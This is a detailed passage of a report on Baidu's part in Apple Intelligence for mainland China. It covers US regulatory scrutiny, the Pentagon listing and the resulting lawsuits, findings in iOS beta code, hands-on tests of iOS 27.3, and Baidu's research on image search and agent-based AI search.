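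Trade tensions can't fully explain the delay, because Samsung had put Baidu's Ernie on phones in China by early 2024. This showed that a foreign phone maker could offer AI features by relying on a Chinese company's model. Apple also wanted to run its own model on the phone, which gave regulators more to examine. Trade tensions may have further slowed an already difficult application.

### Questions in Washington

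American officials were examining Apple's partnership with Alibaba while the Chinese applications were pending. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the White House and the House of Representatives' select committee on China had raised concerns about it with Apple. They asked about the terms, what data Apple would pass to Alibaba and what commitments Apple would make to Chinese regulators. Apple's executives reportedly could not answer most of the committee's questions.

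The officials worried that Apple would help a Chinese company improve its AI by giving it many users and their requests. The reported questions were about Alibaba, which by then had the main role, not Baidu.

Some details have since become public, including Alibaba's promise not to train its models on Apple users' requests. The July registration makes Apple's Shanghai company answerable to the CAC for its service. The financial terms are still secret.

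Tolomia noted in July 2026 that members of Congress were considering legislation to restrict American companies' use of Chinese AI technology. The effect on Apple's Chinese release would depend on whether the law covered products sold only in China, where Apple could not simply use its American suppliers.

### Baidu and Alibaba on the Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies every year. A company can qualify without making weapons if it has ties to the Chinese military or to certain government bodies, or if it contributes to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", a policy of using civilian technology and companies for military purposes.

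Baidu and Alibaba first appeared on the Pentagon's list of companies it says aid China's military on 13 February 2026, but only for a few minutes. The Pentagon withdrew that version without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). The version it published on 8 June differed only in adding two memory chip makers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*.

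The Pentagon gives the same two reasons for designating Baidu and Alibaba in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It says each is indirectly affiliated with SASAC, the body that manages China's state-owned companies, and contributes to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with MIIT, China's industry ministry. It makes more serious claims about some other companies, linking the security company Qihoo 360 to China's Ministry of State Security, for example, and the drone maker JOUAV to the army. Neither Baidu's entry nor Alibaba's mentions Apple, phones or AI.

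In *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the American firm Holland & Knight, describe the MIIT connection as "projects" with the ministry but give no examples. The Federal Register entries contain only the word "affiliated". It is therefore hard to tell from the public record what Baidu is supposed to have done for the Chinese military.

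Both companies were still on the list in late October 2026, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). No removal has been reported since, so both are very likely still on it in early December.

### What the listing forbids

The listing restricts business with the Pentagon. It does not freeze Baidu's assets or forbid American companies to work with it. Kobes and colleagues describe several restrictions that take effect at different times:

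| Subject | Start | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | December 2024 | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with companies that use the same lobbyists as a listed company |
| AI products | January 2026 | Contractors may not use a listed company's AI for Pentagon work without a waiver |
| Direct purchases | June 2026 | The Pentagon may not buy goods, services or technology from listed companies or companies they control |
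| Indirect purchases | June 2027 | The Pentagon may not buy goods or services that include those of listed companies |

Apple's use of Baidu in China does not by itself break any of these rules, but the ban on AI products could affect individual users. If an employee of an American defence contractor in Shanghai used Qwen on a Chinese iPhone to draft a document for a Pentagon project, the employer could be in breach. An image search through Baidu might raise the same problem if the Pentagon regards it as an AI product.

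The ban on indirect purchases could be wider because it covers contractors' supply chains. The Pentagon has not yet decided how far down the chain it applies, including whether it covers parts of parts. iPhones sold in the United States use different AI suppliers, which should keep Baidu's image search and Qwen out of phones that the Pentagon buys there. Selling to the Pentagon or its contractors would give Apple a stronger reason to keep the Chinese and U.S. versions separate.

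Export controls could affect the partnership. American rules restrict the transfer of some hardware, software and technology to military users in China. Kobes and colleagues call a place on the Pentagon's list a red flag, so a supplier has to investigate before transferring anything the rules cover, although the listing does not automatically make Baidu a military user. They mention research collaborations and sending a listed company specifications for custom-made items. Apple has to make these checks before it gives Alibaba or Baidu controlled technology to adapt their services to the iPhone. Training a model together would probably require more checks than connecting a button to an existing image search.

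The listing also makes the US Treasury more likely to add a company to a separate list that bars Americans from trading its shares. Such a ban would hurt Baidu and its investors much more than losing Pentagon contracts. The Treasury makes that decision separately, and the June listing did not restrict trading in either company's shares.

### The companies' replies

Baidu and Alibaba immediately rejected their listing by the Pentagon. According to Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026), Baidu said there was no credible justification for its inclusion. Alibaba denied being a military company or part of a military-civil fusion strategy and threatened legal action.

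Baidu also tried to reassure investors in a stock exchange announcement. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, it said that the list was not a sanctions list, that the purchasing restrictions would not affect its business and that investors could still trade its shares. The points about sanctions and trading match the lawyers' description. The claim about its business is plausible because Baidu earns its money mainly in China, but it leaves out the extra checks that American partners such as Apple may have to make.

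Alibaba sued the Pentagon in a federal court in California two weeks after the listing. According to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026), the company argued that it had no relationship with SASAC, held no military licence and dealt with MIIT because every company operating in China must, including American ones. "A regulator is not an affiliate," its lawyers wrote. Apple, for example, needed MIIT's permits to release its own AI features. Alibaba's argument would be weaker if the Pentagon could show that its ties to the ministry went beyond regulation, as the law firm's word "projects" suggests.

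On 26 October a federal judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction limited to lobbying. It bars the Pentagon from denying contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists. Alibaba stays on the list while its case continues, and the order, as Baptista and Chen describe it, does not extend to Baidu's lobbyists.

Other companies have had some success challenging their listings in court. In August 2026 a court blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. An appeals court also told a lower court to reconsider the case of the drone maker DJI, after finding merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified records did not support the Pentagon's conclusion. No lawsuit by Baidu has been reported, but a ruling that ordinary regulation by MIIT does not count as affiliation would undermine one of the two reasons for Baidu's listing, though not the other, its alleged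 link to SASAC.

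## Code found in test versions of iOS

On 23 June 2026, a blogger called One Jailbreak found the name "Baidu Visual Search" in a test version of iOS 27. Three weeks later, Chinese newspapers citing unnamed sources reported that Baidu was building a search feature for Apple. The blogger's evidence came from Apple's own software, but it supports only the claim that Baidu would supply image search. Two other finds from 2026 help explain how Apple put the Chinese version together.

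### How outsiders read a test version

Developers get test versions of iOS weeks or months before the public does, and the files contain code for features that testers can't see yet. Bloggers and journalists unpack the files and look for text strings (the labels and explanations that iOS shows on screen) and the names of modules (pieces of software that each do one job). Occasionally Apple switches on an unreleased feature by mistake, and people can try it for a while.

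*iOS 27 beta 3/4*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a developer's attempt to activate Siri AI on an iPhone 15 Pro. The phone's log recorded hundreds of checks on whether it was allowed to run the feature, and every check found that it was not. The developer suspected a fault in Apple's delivery system. Whatever the cause, some of the software for Siri AI was on the phone, but its owner could not use it.

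A string in the code is a sign that Apple is preparing a feature, but Apple may still change or drop it. MacRumors inferred the features in *4 New Apple Intelligence Features Found in Apple Code* (2026) from the names of individual strings, and said it could not be certain that they would work as described or appear in iOS 27 at all.

Apple's preparations for China led to wrong predictions more than once. In June 2025, iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China* predicted the Chinese release in iOS 18.6, although Apple had not published a list of changes. PhoneArena's *Next two iOS updates big news for Apple Intelligence* suggested that new Chinese language support in iOS 26.1 might prepare for a launch in iOS 26.2 and 26.3. Both sites also relied on predictions by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman. None of these versions brought Apple Intelligence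 to China.

### The accidental release of 31 March 2026

In the early hours of 31 March, a menu called "Apple Intelligence and Siri" appeared in the settings of some Chinese iPhones running the public release of iOS 26.4. Users could turn on translation, photo clean-up, Visual Intelligence and several other features until Apple withdrew them about three hours later, according to CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch* (2026). City News Service reported that people who had already downloaded the AI model lost access too. Apple could evidently switch the features off remotely, without an iOS update.

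Gurman quickly called the release a mistake. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026) lists the reasons: Apple would not launch AI in China without an announcement or in the middle of the night there, the features relied on Google's image search, which does not work in China, and Apple lacked regulatory approval. The use of Google is stronger evidence than the timing or lack of publicity, which concern Apple's habits. Apple later blamed a software glitch.

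Gurman also wrote that the Chinese version had "been ready to go for months", as quoted in MacTech's *Apple accidentally rolls out Apple Intelligence in China* (2026). But the version that users received lacked a working Chinese image search. Baidu may not have finished its part, or the glitch may have switched on the international settings instead of the Chinese ones, in which case we can learn very little from the incident about Apple's Chinese suppliers.

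Some screenshots showed the system replying that it was based on Baidu's Ernie when users asked which model it was. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally rolls out in China* (2026) reported that L0vetodream, who publishes leaks about Apple, also believed that Apple was using Baidu's model, which would have given Baidu a much larger role than image search. The screenshots are weak evidence that Ernie was running on those phones. Language models often give the wrong name when asked what they are, partly because they have learned from text about other models, and screenshots are easy to fake. Apple had also reportedly turned to Alibaba more than a year earlier.

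### "Baidu Visual Search" in iOS 27 beta 2

STAR Market Daily reported that One Jailbreak found Baidu's name in ExtensionKit, the Apple software that lets other programs load extensions. An extension is a small program that adds one function to an app or to iOS itself, as a third-party keyboard does. It runs separately from the program that uses it, so Apple can replace an extension without rebuilding the rest.

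Judging only by the extension's name and location, Baidu's search is probably a replaceable part of Visual Intelligence. The camera feature would send a picture to the extension and display the results. Apple could use Baidu's search in China and Google's elsewhere behind the same button, which fits the appearance of Google in March. The published reports do not describe the extension's code or establish whether Apple or Baidu wrote it. Apple may have added it between March and June, or it may have gone unnoticed in earlier versions.

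Baidu's module came with iOS, so iPhone owners probably don't need Baidu's app to search with it. Developers of ordinary apps have to connect them to Visual Intelligence themselves, and Apple demonstrates how in a developer session, using a music app. The developer defines what the app can return, such as albums and concerts, and then writes a query that lets Visual Intelligence search for them. When a user photographs an album cover, the matching albums and concerts appear in the results. The shopping app Dewu presumably connects this way.

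DoNews identifies the service behind the Search button as 百度识图, Baidu's existing public image search. If the module only connects the iPhone to that service, Baidu had fairly little to build for Apple. That would be hard to reconcile with the July reports that Baidu was concentrating on developing an AI search feature, unless Baidu also made a special version for the iPhone or was working on something Apple has not released.

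### The strings in iOS 27 beta 5

MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27 Beta 5* (2026) covered the release of the fifth test version on 10 August. Two days later, TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) described strings that the Chinese site IT Home had reported. They explained how Apple Intelligence would handle data in mainland China:

- The phone would process users' requests itself. It would not send them to Apple or to the unnamed local company that provides the required security mechanism.
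- The phone would download the security mechanism and update it automatically.
- Apple would collect some information anonymously and share it only in aggregate.

The strings gave no launch date.

The automatic updates are probably the most important detail, because they would let the local company change what it blocks without waiting for the next version of iOS. This may have made Apple's on-device model more acceptable to the CAC.

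Bloomberg had described something similar in February 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report*, Alibaba was building a system on the phone that would analyse and modify Apple's AI models and filter content to meet government requirements, without the user knowing. Alibaba is therefore the most likely supplier of the security mechanism, but the strings appeared eighteen months after that report, and Apple could have changed its plans in the meantime. It is also unclear whether "modify" means blocking an answer, rewriting it or changing the model itself.

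If Alibaba is the supplier, the privacy promise in the strings cannot cover all of Apple Intelligence, because Alibaba receives the questions that users send to Qwen. For the same reason, the promise does not protect pictures that users send to Baidu. It probably applies only to features that run on the phone.

### Apple's model and the outside services

The model on the phone is apparently Apple's own. Apple reportedly trained it for China with Alibaba's support. Reuters cited three people in a 14 August report, carried by The Standard, and described the model as a departure from Apple's earlier plan to rely on Chinese companies' models. The model would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own model in the country. Reuters could not establish how Apple's model and the Chinese ones would work together.

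In October, 爱范儿 gave a clearer account of a two-layer design, in which a version of Apple's own models customised for mainland China runs on the phone and Qwen extends it from servers. The security mechanism is an additional part on the phone. Baidu's image search is an outside service, separate from Qwen.

Nobody has published the size of the Chinese on-device model. Apple's newest on-device models outside China have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and 爱范儿 wrote in July that they required an iPhone with the A19 Pro chip. The Chinese version also runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, which has an older chip. The Chinese model is therefore probably from an earlier generation, at least on those phones.

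According to 爱范儿, a foreign iPhone also uses these Chinese services while it is in mainland China if its Apple account has a billing address there or if nobody has signed in to an account. Baidu could therefore be the default image search on some iPhones that Apple sold elsewhere.

### One image search, step by step

Suppose someone in Shanghai sees a lamp in a café and wants to find a similar one. The table shows how the request moves through the system.

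| What happens | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The iPhone uses the Chinese version because the owner bought it in mainland China | Documented | 爱范儿's account of the rules |
| The phone downloads and updates the security mechanism | Documented as a plan | Strings in iOS 27 beta 5 |
| The owner points the camera at the lamp and presses Search | Documented | DoNews' test of iOS 27.3 |
| Visual Intelligence loads Baidu's extension and gives it the picture | Inferred | The name and location of the module |
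| The extension sends the picture to Baidu's servers, which look for similar ones | Inferred | Baidu's picture collection is too large for a phone |
| The security mechanism checks the picture or the results | Unknown | The strings describe requests that the phone processes itself |
| Similar pictures appear on the screen, from Baidu by default | Documented | DoNews' test of iOS 27.3 |

The check is the least certain step. Apple may check image searches the way it checks its other AI features, or it may leave the checking to Baidu, which already has to follow Chinese rules on search results. Apple's language model is not known to be involved in the request, although the phone might use another model to pick out the lamp from its surroundings.

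If the owner pressed Ask instead, the picture would go to Qwen. For a spoken request, Siri first has to determine whether Qwen would handle it better. Apple's on-device model probably does this, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Whether Qwen is the underlying model

Accounts disagree about whether the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence uses Alibaba's Qwen model. In 2025, BGR took Alibaba's release of Qwen3 for MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips, as a sign that Qwen3 would power Apple Intelligence. But Alibaba had released it to developers in general, which made it poor evidence of Apple's plans. TechNode wrote in July 2026 that Qwen would provide the underlying AI capabilities, and 爱范儿 reported at the time that the Chinese version used Alibaba's model. Even after Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own model, The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model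 for China* claimed in its headline that Apple had "handed the brain to Alibaba".

Later evidence suggests that Qwen is a service that Apple's software calls when needed. In early August, Apple published a Chinese guide to connecting Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools on a Mac, then deleted it without explanation. Users would not need to connect Qwen if it were already running the whole system. By October, 爱范儿 was treating Apple's own model as the foundation and Qwen as an extension. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) reports that Siri passes only some requests to Qwen in the November test version.

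Government records suggest the same thing. 凤凰网's *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026) noted that Apple Intelligence and Alibaba's models have separate registration numbers, and concluded that Apple's and Alibaba's models coexist, at least for regulatory purposes.

Alibaba's "support" for the training may have consisted of computing power, Chinese text or help with filtering. But Apple could also have started from one of Alibaba's models, or trained its own model on Qwen's answers, and registered the result under its own name. In that case, TechNode's description would be partly right, even though the phone contacts Qwen only for some requests. Neither explanation requires Ernie, and the March screenshots are the only reported technical sign of it in Apple's software.

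## Hands-on tests of the iOS 27.3 beta

Apple released the first iOS 27.3 beta to developers early on 4 November 2026, Beijing time. Testers found Baidu only behind the Search button in Visual Intelligence, and they found Qwen in Siri.

The two most detailed tests come from the same publisher. APPSO, 爱范儿's sister site, tested the software on an iPhone 16 Pro, and DoNews relayed its findings at 7:39 that morning. 爱范儿 published its own test the following night without specifying the iPhone model. APPSO and 爱范儿 both identified Baidu as the default for image search, but their staff may have shared findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated publications.

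Both sites also worked quickly. MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) reported the release at about 2 a.m. Beijing time, so APPSO probably had less than six hours to install the update and write about it. 爱范儿 said the update was 12 gigabytes and warned that some features would not work properly for another day or two, while the phone indexed its contents.

### Features in the Chinese release

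The table combines Apple's feature list, as 凤凰网 summarised it, with the two sites' results. Owners have to set both the phone and Siri to Simplified Chinese or English.

| Feature | What it does | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Live Translation | Translates messages, calls and face-to-face conversations | A delay of less than a second, and good enough for a fluent conversation |
| Writing Tools | Rewrites, proofreads and summarises text; Qwen writes new text | Available in WeChat and other apps, but a curt reminder about a late proposal still sounded stiff in the "friendly" style |
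| Clean Up | Removes objects from photos | Good with distant objects on plain backgrounds; blurred patches on grass and pebbles |
| Photo search and memory films | Finds photos by description and makes short films from them | Had to wait for the index |
| Notification tools | Summarise notifications and put urgent ones first | Summaries had to wait for the index |
| Email tools | Summarise emails, suggest replies and put urgent emails first | No results reported |
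| Recording summaries | Summarise transcripts of calls and voice notes | No results reported |
| Genmoji | Creates emoji from descriptions | Worked |
| Visual Intelligence | Answers questions about, translates or searches for what the camera sees | Worked, with Qwen and Baidu |
| Siri | Accepts typed requests and keeps track of a conversation | Managed simple requests, but not two tasks in one sentence |

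APPSO's iPhone became noticeably hot at room temperature, and the Photos app occasionally crashed. Such problems are common in a first test version.

APPSO also reported that the Qwen option in Writing Tools can generate images as well as text. This probably explains why Apple's network access permits include Alibaba's image model.

### What Apple left out

Siri AI is the biggest omission. 凤凰网 noted in its guide that no feature in the Chinese release lets Siri carry out a task across several apps.

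Language is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the international test version of iOS 27.3 already supports Siri AI in Traditional Chinese, according to 爱范儿. Hüber points out in *Qwen-Chatbot* that Siri AI is missing in the European Union as well as in China.

The Chinese approval appears to have concerned older software, judging by a number in the permit for the folding iPhone Duo. 澎湃新闻 gives the registration number of Apple's model, which contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are a date, the number dates from June 2025, a year before Apple announced Siri AI.

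According to 爱范儿's *iOS 27正式版体验* (2026), the international version of iOS 27 also has a new Siri button in the camera app, which lets users ask about objects and search for them. Baidu's image search is part of the older Visual Intelligence screen. If Apple brings Siri AI and the new button to China, it will have to decide again whose search to use there, and may not choose Baidu.

Besides Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji, Apple has left out the separate Siri app, as 凤凰网 reported, citing MacRumors.

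### One shoe and three buttons

A shopper who sees a pair of running shoes with an English label can open Visual Intelligence with the camera button on most recent iPhones. For the iPhone 15 Pro, Techritual's *【教學】如何在 iPhone 上使用 Visual Intelligence 進行實時圖像識別*, a guide to the international version, recommends using the lock screen or Control Centre.

The shopper first presses Ask and types, "Can I run in the rain in these?" The phone sends the picture and the question to Alibaba's Qwen, which writes an answer. If Qwen misidentifies the shoe model, it could give confident but wrong advice. 爱范儿 similarly suggests photographing a skin-care product and asking about its main ingredients and purpose.

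The Translate button turns the English label into Chinese. Neither site identifies the company that provides the translation. It is probably Apple, because Apple's Live Translation uses a model on the phone, but the testers did not check whether the camera uses the same model.

APPSO described all three buttons (Ask, Search and Translate), while 爱范儿 mentioned Ask and Search as the main two. Translate may appear only when the camera detects foreign text. According to Techritual, Ask and Search are always available in the international version, and the other options depend on what the phone recognises.

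Finally, the shopper presses Search, and Baidu returns pictures of similar shoes from its search results. 爱范儿 attributes the matches to Baidu's "visual model". Neither site reports a written answer from Baidu.

If a shopper has installed Dewu, it appears in the list of search services and can show similar shoes on sale in the app. 爱范儿 also found Guitar Wiz, a little-known app for looking up guitar chords, in the list. Apple has evidently opened the feature to small developers without requiring a partnership like Baidu's.

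In June, the blogger One Jailbreak had thought the code mentioning Baidu was groundwork for several search partners, according to IT之家's *苹果iOS 27 Beta 2固件代码曝光，百度视觉搜索组件现身* (2026).

The open list makes Baidu's position less secure. Someone who photographs a shoe often wants to buy it, and a shopping app can sell them the shoe, while Baidu mainly offers pictures. 爱范儿 hoped that Taobao would join the list. Alibaba, which owns Taobao and supplies the answers for Ask, would then also compete with Baidu to provide results for the Search button. Baidu would still benefit from being the default, especially among users who never look at the list. The tests do not show whether users can permanently choose a different default.

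### What Siri answers and what it gives to Qwen

Siri can set an alarm or answer an everyday question without help from Qwen. It can also follow a correction made within a request, as in APPSO's example of a user who asks for an alarm at seven, changes it to half past eight and adds a label. But 爱范儿 found that a slightly roundabout question still confused Siri, and that its control over the phone had hardly improved.

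爱范儿 asked Siri for a four-day travel plan for the Jiuzhaigou nature reserve in Sichuan. Siri passed the request to Qwen, which took seven or eight seconds to answer. The answer only briefly outlined hotels and sights, and 爱范儿 found it much worse than the Qwen app's answer to the same request. Apple may have requested short answers to fit Siri's small window, or Siri may use a different Qwen model from the app. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

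APPSO found that the Qwen app, which Siri can pass errands to, also connects to companies outside Alibaba, such as the courier SF Express and the transport service Hello.

Neither site reported a Baidu result in Siri. The best evidence is that Siri gave up on the travel plan when 爱范儿 declined to use Qwen. 爱范儿 recalls that the old Siri answered harder questions with a few web links, which came from Baidu by default on Chinese iPhones.

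That was only one request. Baidu might still provide web links for a question about today's news or a football result, because a language model needs a search engine or another source of fresh information to answer it. Neither site reported testing such a question.

### The July claims compared with the test version

The July 2026 reports made three claims about Baidu's work and one about the release date. The first beta confirms only the claim about images.

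| Claim in July | Evidence by December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu is building a search feature that handles images | The Search button uses Baidu by default | Borne out |
| The feature also handles text | Neither site reported a text search by Baidu | Not borne out so far; partly untested |
| Baidu is helping to improve the Chinese Siri | Siri has improved, but the known outside help comes from Qwen | Not borne out so far; hidden work untested |
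| The features will arrive with the autumn iOS release | iOS 27 came out in September without them in China | Wrong |

The claim about text is hard to judge because 钛媒体 and the other outlets did not explain what the feature would do with text. If they meant that users could type a question and get an answer from Baidu, the beta shows no sign of this. If they meant that Baidu could read text inside a picture, its image search may already do so. A tester could check this by photographing a page from a book, pressing Search and seeing whether Baidu finds the book or just other pictures of printed pages.

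A third possibility is a search that combines a picture with a written question. The iPhone now offers this through Ask, but Qwen provides it.

Chinese users are getting a better Siri, but the July claim tied this improvement to Baidu, and neither test supports that link. Apple could have used Baidu's technology without displaying its name, for example to understand Chinese place names, but there is no evidence that it did. Apple also had little need for Baidu's language models once it had its own model and Qwen.

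The beta also contradicts the October headline in 钛媒体 that put Baidu in charge of Visual Intelligence, since Qwen answers users' questions in that feature. Baidu's reported role in Siri is still unconfirmed.

TechNode was wrong about the timing. Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 15 September, Beijing time, and the iPhone Duo did not get its updated permit until 29 September. The forecast was reasonable in July, because Apple releases its main iPhone update every September, but the Chinese features were not yet cleared for sale on that phone. The mistake is weak evidence of how well the sources knew Baidu's work, since the date also depended on the regulator.

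### What the tests could not detect

The testers inferred the suppliers from what they could see on the phone. This is good evidence for the Search button, where users can choose Baidu from several services, but weaker evidence for Siri, because a company can supply information without its name appearing.

Neither site reported examining the phone's network traffic. A developer could route the iPhone's connection through a computer and record which servers it contacts after someone asks Siri a question. Encryption would hide the question but usually not the server's address. Contact with Baidu would support the October claim, while finding none would count against the claim without disproving it, because Apple or Alibaba could pass requests to Baidu from their own servers.

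The tests also give little evidence of how good Baidu's image search is. 爱范儿 found it quick, but neither site counted how often it identified an object correctly or compared it with Google's search in the international version. A popular shoe is an easy test because the web has many pictures of it, and an unlabelled lamp or a local plant would be harder.

The negative findings are also limited because the tests used first-day software. Apple could have switched on another Baidu feature later or offered it only to some users. But a large addition was unlikely, because the release was only about six weeks away and Apple had already published its feature list.

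### From the first test version to the release candidate

Tim Cook told The Paper (澎湃新闻) on 15 October that a test version would be available later that month. It came slightly late, but Apple has otherwise kept to the timetable it announced at the end of October. The dates below are in Beijing time, so they are often a day later than those in American reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 October | Apple announces testing from 4 November and a public release in December |
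| 4 November | Developers receive the first test version |
| Mid-November | Developers receive the second |
| 1 December | Developers receive the third |
| 2 December | Members of the public who have signed up for testing receive the third version |
| 8 December | Developers receive the release candidate |

MacRumors' *Apple Seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026) explains that a release candidate is the version Apple will send to everyone if it finds no further bugs, so iOS 27.3 had not reached the general public when that article appeared. In *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate*, van Genabith (2026) expected the final version in the week beginning 14 December. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) had also pointed to mid-December.

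Nobody has reported a change in Baidu's role since the first beta. 快科技's article on the third beta mentions Qwen but not Baidu. On 2 December, a month after testers had seen Baidu's image search on the phone, MacDailyNews still referred to Baidu's "reported involvement". Neither article describes a new test of the Search button, so they are weak evidence that the button has stayed the same.

van Genabith also reports that iOS 27.3 introduces limits on AI use, and that some testers reached their daily limit after a few fairly simple requests. It is unclear whether the limits apply to the Chinese version. A limit on Qwen would restrict Ask and Siri's harder answers, but it need not affect an image search that runs on Baidu's servers.

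Baidu can also change those servers without waiting for an iOS update. It could improve the matching, add shopping links or put a written answer above the pictures, if its agreement with Apple allows it. The search Chinese users get in December may therefore differ from the one testers saw in November, even if Apple's software is the same.

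## Baidu's research on image search and AI search

Baidu's researchers have published papers on both image search and AI search, but none describes the service Baidu built for Apple. The only results that testers of the iOS 27.3 beta reported from the "Search" button were similar pictures, so the work on image search is the better guide to what Baidu does for iPhone users. The papers on AI search describe what Baidu could have supplied if the July 2026 sources meant "AI search" literally.

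### How image search works

An iPhone user's photo of a lamp in a café may also show a table and another customer, so the software first has to find the lamp. *PP-ShiTu* (2021) describes an image recognition system from Baidu that begins by locating the main object. A neural network then turns that part of the photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the object looks like. Finally, the system finds the stored pictures with the closest embeddings. PP-ShiTu uses the labels of those pictures to name the object, whereas an image search shows the pictures and the pages they come from.

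The network has to learn to give similar objects similar embeddings. *Visual Search at Alibaba* (2021) describes how Pailitao, the company's image search for shoppers, uses customers' clicks to teach the network this. Each training example contains a photo, a picture that matches it and one that doesn't. Training moves the embeddings of the photo and the matching picture closer together and pushes the other picture's embedding away. Clicks from iPhone users would be valuable to Baidu for the same reason, if Apple lets Baidu use them.

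Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the lamp photo has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and Baidu has stored two pictures, A and B. To compare the photo with a stored picture, the software multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together and adds the two results.

| Stored picture | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
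|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |

Picture A ranks first. All three embeddings have a length of 1 (for the photo, 0.6² + 0.8² = 1), so the similarity of any two is the cosine of the angle between them. The photo's embedding is about 16 degrees from A's and 53 degrees from B's, and an identical embedding would score 1. A similarity of 0.96 doesn't mean that A has a 96% chance of showing the same lamp.

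The search engine can still change the order before the user sees it. *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (2018) describes a Microsoft ranking model that combines several kinds of information about each picture. If A came from a broken page and B from a shop that sells the lamp, such a model could put B first.

This step is harder for a general search engine than for a shop. A shop knows the category and price of everything it sells, while the text around a picture on the web may be misleading or missing. Alibaba's system predicts the category of the object in the photo and uses it to decide what sort of product to look for. Baidu must handle photos of anything, including things that are not for sale.

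### Searching billions of pictures

A search engine computes the embeddings of its stored pictures in advance. Alibaba, for instance, updates its collection every day. When a user sends a photo, the system only has to compute that photo's embedding and compare it with the stored ones.

Even comparing embeddings is too much work if the collection is large enough. With a billion pictures and 512 numbers per embedding, comparing a single photo with all of them takes 512 billion multiplications. At four bytes per number, the embeddings alone fill about two terabytes of memory. A popular search engine has to serve many users at once, and they expect answers almost immediately.

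Search engines therefore use approximate lookup. They group similar embeddings beforehand, compare a new photo with the centre of each group, and search only the nearest groups. With 100,000 groups of 10,000 pictures each, searching the 50 nearest groups takes 600,000 comparisons instead of a billion. Engineers can also save memory by cutting each embedding into pieces and replacing each piece with a short code for the most similar entry in a table.

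The drawback is that the best match may be in a group the system never opens. Engineers measure this by recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. Yin and Huang (2023) report in *Puck* that Baidu's lookup software of the same name achieved a recall above 95% on a test set of 10 million embeddings. The software, which sorts embeddings into several levels of groups, also handled more searches per second than two widely used alternatives, Faiss-IVF and HNSW.

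Missing one in twenty neighbours hardly matters when someone is browsing similar lamps, but it matters more when they are trying to identify a particular painting, because there may be only one useful match. High recall also doesn't guarantee that the pictures show the right object. If the neural network gives a lamp and a mushroom similar embeddings, a search for the lamp will return the mushroom even if the lookup is perfect.

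Baidu Geek Talk's *Interview on Baidu's Open‑Source Large‑Scale Vector Search Engine Puck* states that Baidu originally built Puck for very large image searches. This is the closest link between the published research and Baidu's public image search. But another Baidu Geek Talk article, *How Baidu’s GNOIMI Powers Billion‑Scale Rich Media Retrieval*, describes a different engine that searches billions of images, videos and audio files in less than a millisecond. Neither article establishes which software handles iPhone searches in 2026.

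Alibaba has meanwhile moved beyond this design to a single model, described in *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (2026), that takes a picture and text together and directly produces a list of products. A shopper could photograph a lamp and ask for the same one in brass. Alibaba tested the model for about two weeks on roughly 10% of the traffic to Pailitao's combined picture and text search. Transactions rose by 27.04% and total sales value by 8.94%, so the average transaction was worth about 14% less. Alibaba has since extended the model to all users of that search.

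The report covers Alibaba's own shopping service, not the iPhone, but it shows what a search for "images and text" can mean. The July reports about Baidu used that phrase. On the iPhone, testers found that combination only in Qwen's part of the camera feature.

### How Baidu's AI search answers a question

*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Baidu's search department that divides the work among four agents, each a language model with a specific job.

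| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Master | Judges how hard the question is, chooses the other agents and checks their results |
| Planner | Breaks a hard question into smaller tasks and chooses a tool for each |
| Executor | Carries out the tasks, for example by searching the web or running a calculation |
| Writer | Combines the results into an answer |

Easy questions skip most of this process. If a user asks for Emperor Wu of Han's personal name, the Writer can answer from the model's stored knowledge. If a user asks whether today's weather in Beijing is good for going out, the Executor also has to fetch the forecast. The system uses the Planner only for questions that take several steps.

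The paper's main example is the question of whether Emperor Wu or Julius Caesar was older, and by how many years. An earlier kind of AI search would search for the whole question and write an answer from the results. In Baidu's example, this approach gave the wrong answer, Caesar, because the search had not found both birth dates. The Planner instead creates three tasks: find Wu's year of birth (156 BC), find Caesar's (100 BC) and calculate the difference. The answer is that Wu was older by 56 years.

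The plan records which tasks depend on others. The two searches can run at the same time, but the calculation has to wait for both. If a search fails or the results are incomplete, the Master has the Planner change only the affected part of the plan.

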